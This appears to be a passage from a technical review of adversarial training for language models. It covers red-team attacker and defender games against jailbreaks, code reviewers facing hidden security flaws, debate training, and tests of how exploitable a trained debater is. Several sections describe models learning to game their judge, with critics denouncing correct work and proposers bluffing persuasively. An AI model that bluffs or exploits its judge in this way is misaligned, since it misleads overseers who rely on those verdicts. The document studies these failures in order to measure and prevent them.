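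Two other choices made training more stable. The judge compares two responses and picks the better one, because language models compare responses more reliably than they score them. The training games are generated by models whose weights are running averages of the weights of the models in training, and the researchers keep these averaged models at the end. Paulus and colleagues removed these features one at a time, using a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Their evaluation differs from the previous table's, so the percentages are not comparable.

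| Defender | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| AdvGame, attacker not trained to win | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| AdvGame, responses scored separately | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| AdvGame, no averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% |

Averaging the weights mattered most, and training the attacker mattered least. When the attacker was not trained to win, the defender was nearly as safe on HarmBench, but attacks on WildJailbreak succeeded about twice as often. This result falls between Google DeepMind's and Arcadia Alignment's findings on frozen critics in debate.

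A fixed attacker may do so well partly because the defender sees each attack before it responds. Paulus and colleagues point out that, in an idealised version of the game, the best response to a given prompt does not depend on the attacker's policy. The defender then has no reason to cycle, and a learning attacker is useful mainly for finding prompts that the defender handles badly. A critic that reads the proposal first is in a similar position to the defender, but a proposer that must write before seeing the critique is not.

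AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in several ways at once, so its advantage does not show that separate weights are better. A version with separate weights and the new reward, but with ordinary scores and reinforcement learning, still let through 14.9 per cent of attacks on HarmBench. Training for safety also reduced the share of disguised but harmless requests that a Llama model answered, from 98.8 to 69.9 per cent.

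### Variety that is only superficial

Self-play produced more varied attacks than training against a fixed defender, but variety is hard to measure. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, studied a game in which a Challenger writes mathematics questions and a Solver answers them. Both start as copies of the same model. The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the Solver's answers to a question agree, which suggests that the question's difficulty is right. The Solver trains on its own most common answer, so the game uses no outside judge.

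An earlier system, R-Zero, penalised the Challenger for writing similarly worded questions in the same batch. Li and colleagues found that this penalty fell during training while repetition rose, which they call the "diversity illusion". The Challenger was reusing questions from earlier rounds, which the penalty did not cover. It was also changing the story without changing the mathematics, for instance by replacing chickens and rabbits with cars and wheels.

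The remedy is to keep a record of all past questions and penalise new ones that resemble them. A second model turns each question into a short program that would solve it, so that the comparison is based on reasoning instead of wording. About 30 per cent of the Solver's training questions also come from earlier rounds, much as a league keeps old opponents in play.

With a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven mathematics tests was 50.7 per cent after three rounds, compared with 49.1 per cent for R-Zero. It rose to 52.6 per cent after five rounds, whereas R-Zero usually levelled off or declined after three. The gain over R-Zero at three rounds is small, so the main benefit is that training can continue for longer.

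A debate league could seem diverse because it stored fifty critics, even if they all raised the same objection in different words. KataGo had the opposite problem, as ring attacks that looked alike to people each needed a new defence. Comparing critics' texts could therefore lead a developer to overestimate or underestimate their diversity. The payoff table in PSRO may be a better guide, since critics with the same win rates against the same proposers often add little to each other's training, however differently they write.

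### Populations of language models

Very few projects have trained whole populations of language models against each other. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) came closest to PSRO in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*. They built populations of attackers and defenders that converse over several turns, and used equilibrium solvers and fictitious play on the meta-game to choose how to mix them. A diversity measure favoured attackers unlike the existing ones. They wanted to avoid the narrow range of attacks produced by earlier training against a fixed defender, where 54.7 per cent were questions about stealing. They report that their method found more varied attacks and improved both attackers and defenders.

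Ma and colleagues also found that the game is shaped like a spinning top, with many cycles among players of middling skill and fewer among the weakest and strongest. They take this as confirmation that a population is necessary. The cycles are a good reason to try training with a population, but they do not show that it would beat self-play with the same compute.

The most recent example is *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which trained four attackers and four defenders on computer code. An attacker completes a programming task while hiding a known type of security flaw in the code, and a defender reviews the result. A program runs the code to check that the flaw is real, so an attacker gets no reward for a fake one. The attacker's reward depends on the average performance of all four defenders. Every 50 rounds, a modified copy or a blend of stronger players replaces the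 weakest.

The study used a population because a single attacker and defender settled on one strategy and then both stopped learning. The defender's reward kept rising even after the attacker had stopped improving, so the study measured progress against past opponents and an outside attacker rather than by reward.

The population also provides the baseline for each update. Players in the same role face the same task and opponents, and each player's advantage is its reward minus its peers' average reward. With two players, the variance of the advantage is 2σ²(1 − ρ), where σ² is the variance of the rewards and ρ is the correlation between the two players' rewards. This is lower than the variance from subtracting one overall average only if ρ is above ½, meaning the task and opponents largely determine the score.

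The resulting defender classified 64.8 per cent of changes correctly, averaged over safe and flawed code, on four applications it had not trained on. Supervised training on security data scored 5.5 points lower. The matched baseline added 2.3 points over a baseline from other tasks. It did no better than comparing several attempts by the same player, but it needed half as many program runs. These comparisons do not isolate the benefit of having four players on each side instead of one.

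Liu, Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 project that used population-based training to defend agents against malicious instructions hidden in the text they read. Pahwa and colleagues cite PopuLoRA, which trains populations to write code. Both PopuLoRA and *Peer Pressure* store each player as a small set of weights added to one shared model. In *Peer Pressure*, each set is about 0.1 per cent the size of the full model, so a thousand stored players would take up about as much space as the full model itself.

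## Comparing the cases: what carries over, how to test it and what it costs

The experiments described so far differ most in whom the learner played and how the results were checked. Another experiment, *PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026), applies AlphaStar's way of choosing opponents to language models. It trained four "teachers" to write programming problems and four "students" to solve them, while a program checked the answers.

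| Case | Opponents in training | Policy kept | Check on exploitability | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small board games, policy gradients | Current version | Latest | Exact calculation | About 49 CPU-hours a run |
| Small board games, neural fictitious self-play | Mostly the opponent's average | Average | Exact calculation | Similar |
| Small board games, PSRO | Mixture of past policies | Mixture | Exact calculation | Similar |
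| KataGo | Current version | Latest | New exploiters, trained from scratch | Over 15,000 GPU-days |
| AlphaStar | Current and stored agents, including exploiters | Latest main agents | Exploiters in the league, unseen set strategies, anonymous humans | 384 TPUs for 44 days |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | Teachers and students matched by rating | All eight | None | Eight GPUs, for 1.31 times as long as one learner |
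| Anthropic | Current version | Latest | Win rate against earlier versions | 50 steps |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Two generations of copies | Latest | Win rate against other checkpoints | 15,024 pairs of speeches |
| MATS project | Current version | Latest | None | About $250 a run |
| Kenton and colleagues | Current version | Latest | Cross-play within one run | More steps than training without a critic |
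| Guan and Hou | Current version | Latest | None | Four days for the largest model |
| OpenAI's provers and verifiers | Verifier: all past provers. Prover: current verifier | Latest | New provers against frozen verifiers | Up to 8,000 steps per attack |

Every debate project kept its latest policy, and none trained a new opponent to beat it. OpenAI's attacks on frozen verifiers come closest, though verifiers act as judges rather than debaters.

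### What carries over to debaters

Self-play with one shared network carries over most directly. It did well in the small board games, and Kenton and colleagues kept it stable in debate by limiting the length of critiques.

However, sharing weights between roles is risky. In the *PopuLoRA* study's baseline, one set of weights both wrote and solved the problems, and by step 100 it was writing programs that did little more than multiply a number by three. One teacher and one student with separate weights avoided this collapse, so separating the roles seems to have mattered more than having a population. The rewards may have contributed to the collapse. A student gets 1 for a correct solution and −0.5 for a wrong one, and the teacher gets the share of attempts that fail, or nothing if they all do. If a share ρ of attempts succeeds, the two rewards add up to 0.5 + 0.5ρ, so the pair gets the most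 reward when every problem is easy. Debaters' rewards always add up to the same total, so the collapse may not carry over to debate. Giving each role its own small set of added weights is still a sensible precaution.

Most language-model training already includes regularisation. Creus Castanyer and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero, but the program that checks answers in their setup cannot be persuaded to accept a wrong one. Debaters probably need the penalty, even if play would not cycle without it, because they could persuade their judge to accept a wrong answer.

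Stored opponents are almost as easy to add. A debate against a stored opponent trains one current player instead of two, so if half of all debates use stored opponents, the players need a third more debates to get the same amount of practice. At the MATS project's prices, this makes a run about 15 per cent more expensive. Exploiters should carry over too, as long as the model they start from can already win some debates.

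Paired comparison helped in safety training but may not carry over to training debaters. Judges that compared two responses made AdvGame's defenders safer than judges that scored each response separately. But when Kenton and colleagues tried paired comparisons without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than it did with verdicts on single solutions, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

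Averaging over past policies carries over to training debaters, but with a drawback. Rudolph and colleagues point out that neither fictitious play nor double oracle guarantees that the latest policy converges. The developer therefore has to deploy the whole mixture or settle for a running average of the weights, which lacks the mixture's convergence guarantee.

Computing a full best response takes a lot of compute because each one is a complete reinforcement-learning problem, and it is not clear how much each round of PSRO improves the population. Hennes and colleagues suggest that equilibrium weights often concentrate on the newest policy, so the next best response overfits to that one opponent. Vinyals and colleagues saw a similar concentration on recent players in AlphaStar's league and took it as a sign of progress without much forgetting. One player entered the equilibrium mixture on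 the day it was created and lost its place five days later, when newer agents dominated it completely. Both interpretations can be right, because recent players may beat all the older ones and still share a weakness that no stored opponent exploits.

None of the debate projects in the table trained debaters with PSRO or a league, gradually reduced the KL penalty, or compared a learning critic with a well-trained frozen one using equal compute. The argument for doing any of these in debate relies on results from other games.

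### A test for a trained debater

A developer could test a debater as follows.

1. Freeze the version of the proposer that will be released, its current critic, the judge, the judge's instructions and the rules of the debate.
2. Set aside questions with known answers, and measure how often the frozen critic wins on them.
3. Try cheap attacks, such as critics that follow a script, or the best of 50 sampled critiques.
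4. Train new critics against the frozen proposer from three starting points: the model from before debate training, a copy of the current critic, and a critic from an unrelated training run. Use two random seeds for each.
5. Save six copies of each critic during training, measure how much more often each wins than the frozen critic, and plot this gain against the training budget.
6. Swap the roles, training new proposers against the frozen critic.

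Weaknesses change during training, so it matters which version is tested. Wang and colleagues found that the exploiter they trained against the latest KataGo also beat a version from about a quarter of the way through the program's training, but did badly against a still earlier one. An attack on that early version did not work well on the later ones. Testing an older version of a debater is therefore weak evidence about the current one.

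Several starting points are needed because a copy of the current critic may share its blind spots, and the original model may be too weak to win. Wang and colleagues started their exploiter from random weights, partly to encourage exploration. Starting from random weights would not work for a language model, so a critic from an unrelated run must provide some of the variety.

Attacks that take little effort sometimes work. One of Wang and colleagues' scripted opponents won almost half its games as white against KataGo before the researchers fixed KataGo's passing. In debate, an obvious script would condemn every solution in harsh language, as the MATS critic learned to do. Sampling 50 critiques for each of 200 solutions would cost about $4 at that project's prices, plus the cost of running the judge. Arcadia Alignment's selection method could then estimate how much the critic could gain,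 without any training.

Swapping the roles removes the need to know the value of the game. In phantom tic-tac-toe, Rudolph and colleagues calculate that the first player scores 0.67 on average at equilibrium, so a second player who loses most games may be playing perfectly. Nobody knows the equilibrium score for debate. Suppose the frozen proposer wins 55 per cent of debates against the frozen critic. The best new critic cuts that to 40 per cent, a gain of 15 points, and the best new proposer raises it to 63 per cent against the frozen critic, a gain of 8. With a win scoring 1 and a loss −1, each percentage point changes the average score by 0.02, so the pair's exploitability is at least ½ × (0.30 + 0.16) = 0.23.

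This is only a lower bound, and luck can still make it too high. If a developer tests dozens of saved critics and reports the best, that critic will tend to be one that got favourable questions, so the developer should measure its gain again on new questions.

A small gain is reassuring only if the attack could have found errors. A developer could check this by training a copy of the proposer to make one particular kind of error and seeing whether the new critics find it. *Approximate Exploitability* did a similar check with games small enough to solve. The critics' training should also continue well past the first plateau, since the KataGo exploiter's win rate stayed low for a long time before it rose.

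When a new critic beats the frozen proposer, the developer should also match it against other proposers. If it beats only the frozen one, it has probably found a weakness specific to that model. If it beats all of them, it may be a better critic or may have found a weakness in the judge.

### Why cheaper measures cannot replace it

A self-play win rate measures how two current players score against each other. Exploitability depends on the best score any other player could get against each of them, which the self-play win rate doesn't measure. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who always throw rock draw every game, but both are as exploitable as possible.

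Ratings rely on stronger players usually beating weaker ones, which doesn't hold for an exploiter. KataGo's exploiter beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, so a rating based on its other games would wrongly predict that it almost never beats KataGo. Arnesen and colleagues used win rates against other checkpoints, which are a reasonable way to track progress but have the same limitation.

Cross-play looks for strong opponents only among stored ones. The highest win rate among them is a valid lower bound on what a best response could achieve, but usually a loose one. For example, if every critic from a run has learned to ignore units, a proposer that confuses metres with feet will look equally strong against all of them. Adding critics from separate runs improves the bound without further training. But after nine rounds of adversarial training, KataGo beat every exploiter from the earlier rounds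 and still lost to new ones.

Swings in performance are also hard to interpret. In the *PopuLoRA* study, the students' success rate repeatedly rose and fell, which Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe as an arms race between teachers and students. The problems did become more complex, which supports this interpretation, but cyclic play would also produce swings. Matching late teachers with early students would help to show how much cycling there was.

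### Beating the opponent and misleading the judge

All of these measures, including the full test, assess play in the game that the judge's verdicts define. They don't measure how often those verdicts are false, so a debater can score perfectly on them even if the judge often reaches false verdicts.

Suppose a proposer can either work carefully and answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly, or bluff and answer only 50 correctly but sound more convincing. The critic can either check the solution for errors or denounce it regardless of its quality. Denunciation easily sways the judge.

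| Proposer | Critic | Right answers | Answers the judge accepts | False verdicts | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Checks | 80 | 78 | 6 | 0.42 |
| Careful | Denounces | 80 | 36 | 52 | 0.12 |
| Bluffs | Checks | 50 | 62 | 18 | 0.30 |
| Bluffs | Denounces | 50 | 48 | 48 | 0 |

The most useful pair of debaters is also the most exploitable. The critic gains by switching to denouncing, which cuts the proposer's wins from 78 to 36 in a hundred. The proposer then gains by switching to bluffing, which raises them to 48. Neither can now gain by switching, so the pair is in equilibrium, the only one in this game. Exploitability has fallen from 0.42 to zero, but false verdicts have risen from 6 to 48 in a hundred.

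A better judge would help here, whereas a better method of finding equilibria would only reach this result sooner. Suppose the judge learns to ignore denunciations that name no specific error. It then accepts 88 careful answers or 82 bluffs when the critic denounces, but only 78 or 62 when the critic checks, so the critic does better by checking. The proposer's best reply is then careful work. Careful work and checking, the best pair in the table, become the only equilibrium, with no change to the training method.

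In the debate experiments so far, proposals kept improving even when critics misled the judge, because right answers still won more often than wrong ones. The example shows what happens when bluffing is rewarded more than careful work, which could become more common as models become more persuasive.

An exploitability test can separate the two quantities if the developer knows the right answers. For example, in 1,000 debates, the frozen proposer might answer 800 questions correctly, and the frozen critic might win 200 debates, 100 against right answers and 100 against wrong ones. Two new critics might then each win 280 debates.

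| Critic | Wins against right answers | Wins against wrong answers | False verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen critic | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| New critic A | 100 | 180 | 120 |
| New critic B | 180 | 100 | 280 |

Both new critics have gained 8 points, so an exploitability curve would show no difference between them. Critic A catches errors that the frozen critic missed, so the developer should add it to the training opponents. Critic B has found a way to make the judge reject correct work. Training the proposer against Critic B might teach it to resist the trick, but might also teach it a trick of its own, so the developer should repair the judge or the rules first.

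When a wrong answer wins, either the critic missed the error or the judge ignored a good objection. A developer can find out which by showing the judge a critique written using the correct answer. If the judge still accepts the wrong answer, a stronger critic may not help. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, a critic that could tell right answers from wrong ones learned only slowly to convince the judge, which suggests that this happens.

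### What each regime would cost

The MATS project estimates that 100 steps of self-play cost $250, a figure we can use to compare the regimes. Those 100 steps contain 51,200 debates. Reading and writing the text of one debate costs about a quarter of a cent, and updating the weights costs slightly more.

Ten rounds of PSRO with separate proposers and critics require twenty best responses, which cost $250 each to train, or $5,000 in total. The payoff table covers 100 pairs, since each of the ten proposers debates each of the ten critics. At 500 debates per pair, that makes 50,000 debates, which cost only about $120 because they involve no training. Including the two starting models would add 21 pairs and about $25. With 500 debates, the measured win rate between two evenly matched players has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, which is probably precise enough to choose training opponents.

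A league of twelve learners costs $3,000 per 100 steps. If each exploiter needs about 100 steps to find an attack and the league resets it ten times, all twelve learners must run for 1,000 steps, which costs $30,000.

| Regime | Runs of 100 steps | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 1 | $250 |
| Self-play with half the debates against stored opponents | 1, with a third more debates | $290 |
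| Self-play with one exploiter | 2 | $500 |
| Exploitability test: three starting points, two seeds, both roles | 12 | $3,200 |
| PSRO, ten rounds | 20 | $5,100 |
| League of twelve, 1,000 steps | 120 | $30,000 |

The exploitability test's cost includes about $170 for testing six saved copies of each new player in 1,000 debates. The full test costs about thirteen times as much as the self-play run it checks, but well below the cost of ten rounds of PSRO. A developer could start with one new critic and one new proposer for $500, and pay for the rest only if neither finds a weakness.

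These figures assume the MATS project's model, prices and text lengths, and a single attempt at each regime with no failed runs. They also assume that a best response takes as many steps as the original self-play run, which is a guess. The two exploiters of the original KataGo needed 0.13 per cent and 14 per cent of the program's training compute, so a first attack on a debater could take much less than the original run. Finding the last weaknesses could take much more.

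Another reason the estimates for exploiters and best responses are somewhat high is that these runs update the weights for only one role, while a self-play run updates both. For the same number of debates, each of these runs costs about a quarter less.

A more careful judge could easily cancel that saving, because the $250 excludes judging. If the judge votes eight times on each debate, as Google DeepMind's did, and reads 4,000 tokens and writes 1,000 for each vote, judging adds about 0.6 cents per debate at the debaters' prices. That would more than double the cost of every regime in the table.

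### Larger models and possible savings

Arcadia Alignment's costs give a rough idea of how much more a stronger model would cost. It paid about one cent per call to Claude Sonnet 4.6, roughly 24 times what the MATS project paid per text. If the cost of updating the weights rose by the same factor, a self-play run would cost about $6,000, the exploitability test about $75,000, ten rounds of PSRO about $120,000 and the long league about $720,000. However, Arcadia Alignment had turned off Sonnet's private reasoning, and debaters that wrote ten times as much would cost at least ten times these amounts.

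For a frontier developer, time may be a bigger obstacle than money. The two roles in a PSRO round can train in parallel, but each ordinary round has to wait for the previous one to finish. If a run takes a month, ten rounds take ten months, and by then the developer may have a newer model. A league trains all its learners at once, so it needs more hardware but less time.

Small adapters reduce the memory that a population needs. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, called low-rank adaptation or LoRA. All the policies share a frozen model, and each one adds its own correction to some of the model's weight matrices. If W is one of those matrices, policy i uses

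W + (α/R) × BᵢAᵢ

where Bᵢ and Aᵢ are thin matrices, R limits the rank of the correction and α sets its scale. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and R = 32, the correction takes 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 1.6 per cent. In the *PopuLoRA* study, each adapter took up tens of megabytes and the shared model tens of gigabytes.

Adapters do not reduce the number of debates, because each learner still has to write and learn from its own. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained eight adapters in 1.31 times as long as one took on the same machine, presumably because a single learner left much of the hardware idle. A developer who rents whole machines could save a lot of money this way until the machines have no spare capacity, but one who pays by the token would save nothing unless the seller passed on the savings.

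Adapters also make it easy to create new opponents. Creus Castanyer and colleagues copied, perturbed or combined adapters in seconds, and the new ones recovered their parents' performance within about 20 steps. This could quickly produce more starting points for exploiters. But they note that genuinely new behaviour still comes from training, so the new adapters may share their parents' blind spots. An adapter may also be unable to learn an attack that training all the weights would find, so an exploitability test should include at least one exploiter with all its weights trained.

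Sharing one network between proposer and critic would reduce ten rounds of PSRO to ten runs, or about $2,500, if the combined runs learn each role as well as separate runs would. If the roles interfere, giving each its own adapter on a shared model would separate them with little extra memory.

When the proposer is frozen and speaks only once, its solutions do not depend on the critic, so the developer can also generate them once and reuse them to train every new critic. In longer debates, the proposer still has to write a new rebuttal to each critique.

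A developer should also compare each regime with letting the proposer think for longer. Arcadia Alignment gave proposers extra reasoning equal in length to their longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still produced more accurate proposals on programming problems and visual puzzles, but the extra reasoning worked better on formal proofs.
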